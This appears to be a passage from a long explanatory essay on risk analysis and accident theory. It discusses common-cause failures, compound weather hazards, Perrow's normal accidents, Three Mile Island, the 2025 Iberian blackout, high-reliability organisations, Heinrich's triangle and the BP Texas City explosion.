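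Shared causes can also raise the score of a precursor. At the hypothetical plant in the previous section, a storm cut the outside power while one generator was broken, and the event scored 0.001 because the other generator had a 0.02 chance of failing. If a tenth of generator failures affect both generators, and nobody knows why the first one broke, the chance that the second also fails is about 0.12, and the score rises to almost 0.006. When NRC assesses a plant's failings, it raises the probability of common-cause failure if the problem could have affected all the redundant components, and it finds that common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the assessed risk.

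The example figure of a tenth is too high for some modern equipment. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for a failure event that disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. From American reactor data for 2006 to 2020, they estimate that when a motor-driven pump in a group of two fails to start, there is about a 1.1 percent chance that the event has disabled both. When the cause is environmental, such as debris or high temperatures, the estimated chance is 3.5 percent.

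An event that disables both pumps counts as two pump failures, so an overall figure of 1.1 percent means that about 2 percent of failures are shared. If each pump has a 0.01 probability of failing, even that small share would make a double failure about three times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently.

Common-cause events at reactors have also become rarer, falling from 32.8 a year across the industry in 1997 to 2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017 to 2020. Complete common-cause failures fell from 5 a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become increasingly difficult to make.

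Their data are also limited to one reactor at a time, so they can't show how often a single cause disables equipment at two neighbouring reactors. Digital controls are a further difficulty because one fault can affect many different components. Ma and colleagues recommend that analysts model those connections explicitly instead of relying on a statistical share.

A measured β is useful because it includes shared causes nobody has explained, provided that they have already produced failures. But β is measured for groups of redundant components, such as two pumps that do the same job. No comparable database records how often dissimilar faults, such as a taped vent and a jammed fan, share a cause, and the argument about new combinations mostly concerns faults of this kind.

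### Compound weather events

Weather data offer a better test of independence than fault reports, because instruments record the weather whether or not anyone thinks it worth reporting. Climate scientists use the term "compound event", which Jakob Zscheischler and his co-authors define as a combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk. The individual drivers or hazards need not be extreme.

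Heat and drought in Europe can coincide up to eight times as often as they would if they were independent, according to work by Manning and colleagues that Schmutz, Vrac and colleagues (2026) cite in *Spatial structures of emerging hot and dry compound events over Europe*. The figure applies to levels of heat and drought that were each exceeded only 5 percent of the time between 1950 and 1979. If the two were independent, they would exceed those levels together 0.25 percent of the time, or on one occasion in 400. Eight times that is 2 percent, or one in 50. They coincide more often partly because a lack of rain in the preceding months promotes summer heatwaves.

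Schmutz and colleagues then asked why the frequency of hot, dry summer months had changed between 1950 and 2023. They used copulas to separate changes in heat and drought from changes in the link between them. Where hot, dry months had become more frequent, the main reason was usually a change in heat, drought or both, and rarely a change in the link. But an analysis that left out the link could be wrong by more than 20 years about when the change exceeded natural variability. A stable link can thus have a large effect on the risk at any one time without explaining much of the trend.

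Ronco, Tilloy and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding hazards increase flood economic losses across Europe*, examined 1,349 floods from 1981 to 2020 and found that 959 of them, or 71 percent, were compound floods, meaning they coincided with or followed another hazard, such as a windstorm, a drought or an earlier period of high water. The costliest 1 percent were all compound floods. Recorded losses averaged about €190 million for each compound flood and €50 million for each of the others.

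The 71 percent figure is weak evidence that the hazards are linked. A flood counts as compound if a windstorm struck the same region in the previous 56 days, and the overlap formula predicts many coincidences when durations are long. If a region has two windstorms a year, about a quarter of unrelated floods would qualify. Large floods are also more likely to qualify because they cover more ground, as Ronco and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore compared floods of similar extent, and found that compounding had the most pronounced effect on losses in localised floods. That comparison is better evidence that combined hazards increase losses than the fact that the largest floods were all compound.

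Hazards of the same kind can also be linked. Planners commonly assume that storm surges follow a Poisson distribution, in which one surge does not change the likelihood of the next. *Global analysis of temporal clusters of storm surges* reports that, for relatively frequent surges, this assumption fails at the vast majority of coastal sites. At 90 percent of sites, the average time to recover between surges is less than two years. Where surges cluster, another surge is more likely to hit a damaged sea wall before it is repaired than if surges occurred independently at the same average rate.

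Some suspected links between failures have little effect. In *The influence of spatial correlations in crop production on global crop failures* (2026), Feng, Zscheischler and colleagues used crop simulations to test whether harvests that fail together make a global shortfall more likely. They found that correlations between the world's major breadbaskets had minimal effect on global production, while correlations between small or neighbouring regions did affect it. In an earlier paper, *Interdependence among subregional crop production affects global crop failure* (2023), the same team identified a distance beyond which the dependence disappears. One caveat is that simulations driven by bias-corrected climate models often miss correlations that appear when the weather input is closer to observations.

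Distant regions can have bad years at the same time by chance, even when they are independent. In *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) studied years in which the share of the world's breadbaskets in drought exceeds the previous record by at least 5 percent. According to the paper, the regional droughts need only be moderately extreme. An analyst who looked only for record droughts in each region could therefore miss a developing global record.

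### Perfect storms and black swans

Paté-Cornell contrasts black swans with perfect storms, which are rare conjunctions of known events whose probability an analyst can calculate. The phrase comes from October 1991, when three storms converged off New England. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that the storms were much more destructive together than they would have been one after another. Most boats stayed in port, as the Coast Guard had recommended, but one went to sea and sank with its crew.

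She argues that analysts can assess such conjunctions in advance with a basic rule of probability:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

If A and B are independent, the second factor is just p(B). For the European figures on heat and drought, that would be 5 percent, and the factor of eight raises it to 40 percent. The analyst's job is to list the classes of scenario that could lead to failure, including outside events that could affect several parts at once, and to estimate each probability given what has already happened. If there are no statistics for the whole system, the analyst can use tests, data on similar parts and expert judgement.

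Fukushima is her example of a disaster that people wrongly called a perfect storm. The plant's designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those of March 2011, according to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk* (2012), a Stanford University release about her work. The plant opened in 1971, about 1,100 years after the first of these earthquakes. Counting one or two such waves in that period, depending on whether the first is included, gives a chance of about 4 to 7 percent over a 40-year life. This estimate is crude, but the risk is far too high to ignore. The 2011 wave was also a common cause of failure, because it flooded nearly all of the plant's backup generators together.

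An analyst cannot put a black swan on the list of scenarios or give it a probability. Paté-Cornell considers true black swans extremely rare, and the AIDS virus is one of the few examples she accepts. A new flu virus would not qualify, because people know that such viruses appear and can watch for early signs. For black swans, she calls for monitoring and a quick response, since an analyst can notice an unusual cluster of illness without having predicted the disease.

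The combinations of precursors discussed here fall between her two categories. She says analysts can assess a perfect storm because people have already observed its component events and how they depend on each other. With a new combination, people may have observed every component without knowing how the components affect each other. Suppose the owner from the earlier example has 100 flats, tenants in 20 of them keep the vents taped over, and each flat's kitchen fan jams once in ten years. A fan will jam in a taped flat about twice a year. The owner could estimate that frequency correctly without knowing what the two faults do together, and so record the overlap as two separate nuisances.

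## How interacting faults produce a failure nobody designed for

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around faults whose combined effect nobody had foreseen. He began with a study of the Three Mile Island accident for the presidential commission, and set out the full theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

### Normal accident theory

Perrow separates component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers had anticipated. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way the designers had not anticipated. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, only this difference separates the two types, regardless of how many people die. In the block of flats, the blocked flue and the dead alarm battery caused a component failure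 accident. The taped vent and the jammed fan would cause a system accident.

Such surprises are more likely in systems with interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another outside the normal production sequence, as when a leaking pipe drips onto the controls of an unrelated machine. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown holds up the next station and everyone can see why. Perrow calls such interactions linear.

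Tight coupling lets the unexpected effects of interacting faults spread. Perrow, quoted in Hidden Cove's *when accidents are normal*, defines it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The missing slack is often time. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a review for hospital staff, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain period once they have begun.

Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes. A simplified version looks like this:

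| | Mostly linear interactions | Mostly complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, mines |

Universities are full of unplanned interactions, but their problems can often wait. If a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can take the class next week. A dam can fail very quickly, but engineers understand how. Nuclear plants have both unplanned interactions and little time to respond, so failures can combine in confusing ways and spread before the staff understand them.

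A system that is both tightly coupled and complex is also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses because there is no time to debate, but complexity requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise. Perrow thought an organisation could not do both at once.

By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. He compared them to dying, which is normal although each person does it only once. His theory predicts that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a system accident however well people run it, though good management can postpone it. *Normal Accidents* (Princeton University Press) argues that extra precautions may add complexity and so create new kinds of accident. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

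### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, workers at Three Mile Island's second reactor were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies its feedwater when the feedwater pumps stopped. Feedwater carries heat away from the reactor's coolant. Without it, the coolant heated up and expanded, and its pressure rose. Within seconds, a relief valve opened to release coolant and the reactor shut itself down, both as intended. Backup feedwater pumps also started, but someone had left valves in their pipes closed, possibly during a test two days earlier. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves.

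The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell. It stuck open, and coolant poured out. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve might have revealed the leak, but the pipe had already been hot for weeks.

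After about two minutes, emergency pumps began injecting water into the reactor. The operators judged how much coolant the reactor held by the water level in the pressuriser, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that regulates the pressure. That level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. The pressure had fallen so far that water elsewhere in the system was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water into the pressuriser and out through the open valve.

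The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in volume can cause a dangerous jump in pressure. So they cut the injection back sharply. More than two hours into the accident, a newly arrived supervisor ordered a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. By then the core was partly uncovered, and about half of it melted.

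The presidential commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that such relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The company had not told its customers. One of the nine was the Davis-Besse event of 24 September 1977, which later scored 10⁻³. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes it in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014). The plant lost feedwater, the relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose, and his crew cut the injection, as all five licensed operators present agreed to do. After about 20 minutes Derivan realised what was happening and the crew stopped the leak. They were also lucky that the reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so its core was producing much less heat.

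Derivan argues that the crews at both plants followed a rule that was sound for most leaks. If a pipe full of water breaks, pressure and pressuriser level fall together, and a rising level means that the system is refilling. But nobody at the manufacturer had correctly worked out what would happen in a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressuriser. The training stressed the rule so heavily that a trainee who broke it would fail the company's exam.

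In November 1977 Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo noting that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped the injection without regard to the pressure. His colleague Walters replied that the crew had acted as they were trained to, and Walters himself still assumed that level and pressure would move together. The memos support Derivan's account of the training. He has an interest in clearing operators of blame, but he admits that his own crew made the same mistake.

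Most of the elements of the Three Mile Island accident were therefore known. The valve had stuck before, the plant's staff had fitted the light themselves, and the level had already misled a crew. The crew in 1979 did not understand how these elements would interact, so that an open valve would raise the level and correctly applying the rule would drain the reactor. Some engineers elsewhere had understood parts of this. That makes Perrow's criterion awkward to apply, because the answer depends on whose anticipation counts.

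The Davis-Besse score looks low given the record at the manufacturer's plants. Relief valves stuck open there ten times, counting Three Mile Island, and one of those cases ended in a core melt. If each case had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage, the chance of any such accident in ten cases would have been only about 1 percent. This is weak evidence, because the cases differed in severity and people only counted them because of the accident. But a risk estimate based on the assumption that operators will probably keep the water flowing is too optimistic if their training tells them to stop it.

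### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected operators, to investigate. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and describes it as the first of its kind.

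The central problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line does both. The amount a line supplies is nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up.

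Most Spanish wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relationship:

reactive power absorbed = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

A plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for each MW it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less, and the grid voltage rises.

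Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page final report, and gives this sequence:

| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in Iberia, 0.63 times a second |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Iberia swings against the rest of Europe, about 0.2 times a second |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and 208 MW of smaller plants disconnect or cut output |
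| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

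The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (REE), traced the first oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz province (*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025). Controllers steadied the grid by reconnecting transmission lines and reducing exports. Because the oscillations had also lowered the voltage, they disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. All these measures raised the voltage, and Bialek regards this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause of the blackout.

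The controllers saw the voltage rising from 12:22 and began reconnecting the reactors. They also ordered a gas plant in the south to start, because conventional plants can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for journalists, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

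At Granada, the voltage on the 400 kV transmission side was 417.9 kV, which was within limits. But the transformer's protection measured the 220 kV side, where the voltage was too high. REE infers that the transformer was still on a setting suited to the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. The controllers could therefore have checked every voltage on the transmission grid and found nothing wrong where the first large disconnection was about to happen.

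As generators dropped out, the frequency fell, and automatic systems began disconnecting customers and pumping stations. This is the standard response to a power shortage, and the panel confirmed that the systems worked as designed, but the disconnections raised the voltage further. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. They also indicate that more inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating machines provide, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

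Some details will probably remain uncertain. According to WattClarity's *Final Report released* (2026), plant owners could not supply fault recordings for some of the disconnections, and some equipment clocks were too inaccurate to establish the exact order.

### What people had seen before

Several contributors to the blackout had appeared earlier. The Iberian grid had oscillated against the rest of Europe's in 2016, after a line failed in France, according to a presentation by the American laboratory NREL. In recordings obtained for Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026), a control room in Barcelona asked REE about a sudden voltage drop on 31 January 2025, and REE's staff described a very strong oscillation. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, excessive voltage caused disconnections that stranded at least ten high-speed trains near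 Madrid, the transport minister told reporters (Claims Journal, 2025).

A similar but smaller failure had happened that morning. Shortly after eleven, the voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kV in five minutes, and railway transformers at two sites near Zaragoza disconnected. The transmission voltage was within its limits, as it would be at Granada. REE calls this a prelude to what may have happened later elsewhere.

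The weaknesses in Spain's grid also predated the 2025 blackout. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* that the energy regulator found signs that companies had broken the rules, in some cases for long periods. The regulator opened nearly 100 proceedings but stressed that this did not establish who caused the blackout. Some generators had also set their overvoltage protection to trip at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

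These events combined in a new way. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports the panel's finding that rising voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators had never before been part of a blackout in continental Europe. Engineers could later explain the individual steps with ordinary physics, and the panel considered the voltage rise a natural consequence of the damping measures. Nobody seems to have asked how much of that rise the grid's protection settings could tolerate.

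The official incident scale would not have helped much. *Informe final sobre el apagón*, a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report (*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal*, 2026), shows that Spanish voltages were more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, but the scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds. The swings earlier that day met none of the scale's criteria. A more sensitive measure might have done better. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* finds unstable voltages throughout the preceding week and proposes an alarm based on how fast the voltage changes, because the voltage level alone is not enough.

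REE's list of what went wrong in the blackout is reasonable, but the number of failures is a poor guide to how unlikely the blackout was. The failures were not independent. Most of the later ones were plants that disconnected as the voltage rose, and each disconnection pushed it higher. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one component, a standard they call N-1. REE counts failures up to N-12 and presents the blackout as extraordinary bad luck. If twelve independent failures each had a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance of all twelve would be 10⁻²⁴, but this calculation doesn't apply when one failure makes the next more likely. REE also has an interest in presenting the blackout this way, since the regulator is investigating its conduct.

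### How protection thresholds turn a disturbance into a cascade

An overvoltage relay protects a plant's equipment by disconnecting the plant when the voltage reaches a set threshold. It has no information about how this affects other plants. Suppose five plants have thresholds of 420, 422, 424, 426 and 428 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage for the remaining plants by 3 kV. At 419 kV, all five stay connected. If a small disturbance adds 1 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 423 kV. The second then disconnects, raising the voltage to 426 kV, which disconnects the third and fourth. The voltage reaches 432 kV and the last plant disconnects.

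If each disconnection adds only 1.5 kV, the same disturbance disconnects one plant, the voltage rises to 421.5 kV, and the cascade stops. Every relay works correctly in both cases. The outcome depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage, how closely the thresholds are spaced, and whether anything lowers the voltage between disconnections.

A simple formula shows how suddenly this can change. If each disconnection causes r others on average, and r is below 1, a single disconnection leads to an expected total of:

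total disconnections = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the cascade can continue until no plants are left. The disturbance near Zaragoza died out, so r was probably below 1 at that place and time, but r can rise within minutes as voltages approach the thresholds. Spain had very little margin because the rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage.

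The faults also followed one another too quickly for people to intervene. Nineteen seconds passed between the disconnections at Granada and Badajoz, which is long enough for automatic voltage control to act but not for a person to decide on and carry out a switching operation. Albustami and Taha developed a check that predicts which relays would operate after a given event, and tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the relays' response time. This shows that the interaction could have been calculated, but because they built the test after the blackout, it does not show that anyone would have run the right check beforehand.

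Protective relays can also stop a cascade by cutting the link it would spread along. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that the voltage trouble stayed largely within Iberia, while the frequency disturbance spread across continental Europe. Disconnecting the lines to France made Spain's position worse but protected the grid outside Iberia. France lost about 7 MW of demand, and one nuclear plant shut down. In Perrow's terms, the relays loosened the coupling between the two systems at the last moment.

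### Accidents without a broken part

Perrow's definition of a system accident requires at least small failures, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen without any. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors in them probably produced a brief signal, as such sensors normally do. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required.

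Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People and automatic devices act to keep a system within required limits. Each relies on a model of the system's current state, which feedback keeps up to date. Accidents happen when the model is wrong, when a necessary action is missing or too late, or when two controllers work against each other. At Three Mile Island, the operators' model was wrong, and both the level gauge and the light reinforced it. In Spain, the measures that controlled the oscillations weakened control of the voltage, and most renewable plants could not respond to voltage.

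Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, argues that people constantly adjust their work to fit the time, equipment and information they have, and that this is usually why things go well. Occasionally, several of these normal variations reinforce each other and produce an effect out of proportion to any of them, which he calls functional resonance. In Spain, solar plants routinely changed their output quickly when prices changed, transformers followed the voltage with a delay, and countries adjusted their exchanges at scheduled times. On most days these variations did no harm.

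If either of them is right, precursor records have a gap that better reporting would not close. A transformer setting that suits the voltage at 12:20 but is wrong at 12:32 is not a fault, so no one would log it. An analyst who combined every recorded fault would still miss accidents of this kind.

The Iberian evidence favours Leveson's account over Hollnagel's because Leveson's leads to a claim that people can check. If the grid lacked enough fast voltage control, a simulation with more of it should end without a blackout, and the panel's simulation did. Hollnagel's account describes well how the grid drifted into danger, but it is little help in predicting which variations will reinforce each other, and people can make almost any accident fit it afterwards. Neither account should draw attention away from the ordinary failures. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power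 requirements less than 75 percent of the time, and incorrect protection settings disconnected plants that should have stayed on.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Perrow placed industries on his chart by his own judgement and acknowledged that he had no reliable way to measure either property. Critics such as the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who also argues that many disasters had clear warnings, consider this a basic weakness. Without a measure, analysts may call a system complex because it has just had a surprising accident, and then explain the accident by the system's complexity.

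The blackout is a good test because Perrow's 1984 chart put power grids among the systems with mostly linear interactions. A defender could argue that grids have changed since then. Bialek makes a similar point when he says that software-controlled electronics are replacing rotating machines whose behaviour followed directly from physics. A critic could argue that the chart was wrong. Settling this would require measuring how complex the Spanish grid was in 1984 and in 2025.

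Tight coupling is easier to measure than interactive complexity. An engineer can compare how quickly a disturbance spreads with how long the available responses take. In Spain the disturbance took 19 seconds to spread from Granada to Badajoz, and the gas plant would have taken 90 minutes to start. Interactive complexity is much harder to measure because it includes interactions that nobody knows about. A rough substitute would be the share of investigated incidents in which the investigators had to add a new connection to their risk model. A low share would suggest that the system has few unknown interactions.

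The prediction that accidents are inevitable is also hard to test because Perrow gave no rate. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out a rate above about 3 per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of a hundred reactors would still have a core melt about every 13 years. The record therefore rules out a very pessimistic version of the theory but is consistent with most others.

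### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems safely: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. On a carrier, aircraft take off and land within metres of fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and leaves within a few years. Yet serious accidents are rare for the number of flights.

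The researchers found an answer to Perrow's management problem. Carriers follow strict orders in routine work, but when the pace picks up, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior person on deck can halt flying if they see a danger. Several people check the same thing, and officers reward those who report their own mistakes. When a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, flying stopped for a search, and the seaman received a commendation the next day.

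This is good evidence that organisation makes a large difference, but weaker evidence that it can prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The researchers chose organisations because of their good records, and did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones. Some of their systems also have more slack than they appear to. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that a mistake with one need not affect another, and an aircraft carrier can often postpone flights. The political scientist Scott Sagan put the two theories to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability view to do well, because the military had ample money and discipline, but he found so many close calls that his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from Leveson's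 group at MIT, proposes a systems approach meant to avoid the limitations of both theories.

The accident at Three Mile Island unfolded slowly enough that better organisation could have helped. The crew had more than two hours to stop the leak, but it continued until a newcomer got it stopped. If the manufacturer had behaved like the *Carl Vinson*'s officers, it would have circulated the Davis-Besse report to every customer. But discipline alone would not have helped, because about a dozen operators at two plants had reliably followed the same mistaken training.

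In Spain, REE's controllers noticed the oscillations, followed an agreed procedure, saw the voltage rising and called for more generating plant. Researchers on high reliability would recognise much of this as good practice, but it helped little in the final 38 seconds. According to the panel, switching by hand was too slow by then, and only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have limited the rise. The panel therefore recommends that grid operators automate their shunt reactors and that renewable plants control voltage themselves.

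## Why measures based on past data miss new hazards

The swings on the Spanish grid before the 2025 blackout met none of the criteria on the official incident scale. Most industries similarly judge their safety by counting past injuries, incidents and equipment failures, and by using risk models built on those counts. These measures can miss a new hazard for five largely separate reasons, so a company that addresses one may still have the other four.

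### Small accidents and large ones

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked in American insurance, analysed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers also believe that small and large accidents have similar causes, so that preventing the small ones will prevent the large ones too. Researchers call this the common-cause hypothesis. (It has nothing to do with the common causes that disable several safeguards at once.)

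Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his data are not available. But Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the general idea on more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012, comparing each mine's incidents in one year with its deaths in the next. Mines with more incidents were more likely to have a death the following year, and the effect was larger for more severe incidents, as the triangle implies. The pattern depended on how they sorted injuries by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* also found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths a year later.

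These results can help a regulator decide which mines to inspect, but they are less useful to a manager deciding what to fix, because two kinds of accident can occur in the same mines without sharing a direct cause. A badly run mine may have both slippery ladders and a weak roof. Sprained ankles would then predict roof falls, but replacing the ladders would not make the roof safer.

Studies disagree on whether accidents of different severity have the same causes. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* reports on-site investigations of 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors. This is evidence against Heinrich's view, though the sample is small and contains no minor accidents. Yorio and Moore cite other studies for and against his view.

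The hypothesis is most doubtful where a site has two very different kinds of danger. For example, a factory might have 100 injuries a year, 96 from slips, cuts and lifting and four from chemical leaks. If a safety campaign halves the first group while neglected pipes double the second, the total falls to 56 even though an explosion has become more likely.

Something like this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a vent stack from the 1950s that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling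 pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the stack, and injured another 180.

The Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a July 2004 presentation in which managers at the refinery told BP's head of refining that its recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Yet leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died at the site in 2004, but BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury. A BP vice president said that executives had decided against intervening further because the injury rate had improved. The federal workplace safety agency could also miss such hazards, because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

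Texas City is strong evidence that injury counts are a poor guide to explosion risk. It is weaker evidence against past data in general, because BP had data showing that leaks were increasing. Managers also had recorded warnings that they did not act on. According to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*, the Chemical Safety Board now considers the tracking of safety performance indicators one of the industry's significant advances. Counting leaks should help prevent the kinds of fire and explosion that leaks are known to cause, but it does little to reveal a danger that involves no leak.

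### When the system has changed since the data

Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, describes how changes by two groups of staff led to a charge heater fire at a chemical plant. The maintenance department had adopted a new way of removing coke, a carbon deposit, from the heater's tubes, and never checked that it worked. Operators had raised the burner pressure to increase production and changed which tubes they fired hardest. This moved the hottest places away from the instruments meant to detect danger. The fire came from leftover coke combined with heat that the instruments did not measure. Even a long run of normal temperature readings would not have shown that the heater was safe under the new firing pattern.

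A failure rate can also become outdated even if the equipment stays the same. Suppose a pump fails once in 10,000 starts on ordinary days and once in 100 on very hot days. If 1 percent of days are very hot, the long-run average will be about two failures per 10,000 starts. If hot days increase to 10 percent, the true rate becomes about eleven per 10,000, more than five times as high. An engineer who averages the new failures with decades of old ones will be slow to notice the increase.

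In the mid-1990s, a large manufacturer studied accidents in which an aircraft's systems played a part, or could have prevented the accident and did not. The Future Aviation Safety Team's handbook reports that in about 70 percent of these accidents, the original design assumptions no longer suited the situation at the time. The aviation system had changed, or the way airlines used the aircraft, or the people flying and maintaining it, or the infrastructure around it.

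The handbook does not name the manufacturer, give the number of accidents studied, or explain how assumptions were judged inadequate. Hindsight probably raised the figure, because an investigator who knows how an accident happened can nearly always find an assumption that didn't hold. A manufacturer also has a reason to blame accidents on changes in the world rather than on a design that was wrong from the start.

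The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't compare the accidents with flights that ended safely. If 10 percent of all flights took place under outdated assumptions, and 70 percent of the accidents did, then flights under outdated assumptions were about 21 times as likely to end in an accident as other flights. If 60 percent of all flights did, they were only about one and a half times as likely, and if 70 percent did, the risk was the same. The study supports the claim that design assumptions often go out of date while aircraft are in service, but it can't show how much danger this adds.

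Sometimes people notice the mismatch in time. The National Academies committee on emerging hazards cites the American rules for certifying aircraft engines, which date from 1965 and deal with engines that burn fuel. In 2020 Safran, an engine maker, applied to certify an electric motor for small aircraft. The rules covered combustion failures, which the motor could not have, but not its high-voltage hazards. Special conditions to fill the gap went out for public comment in 2024. A new motor needs an application, so somebody has to compare it with the rules. Gradual changes in the mix of pilots or the pattern of flights don't need one, so they don't trigger that comparison.

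### Kinds of event that have not happened yet

Even in a system that stays the same, some kinds of event will be missing from the records because they are rare. Statisticians can estimate how likely the next report is to be of a kind nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is very simple:

chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of reports

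Suppose a hospital has 200 incident reports, and 24 of them are the only ones of their type. The chance that the next report will be of a new type is about 24 ÷ 200, or 12 percent. This estimate treats each of the 200 reports as equally likely to have come last. If any of the 24 had come last, it would have been of a new type, because none of the other 199 matches it. The chance of at least one new type in the next ten reports is about 70 percent.

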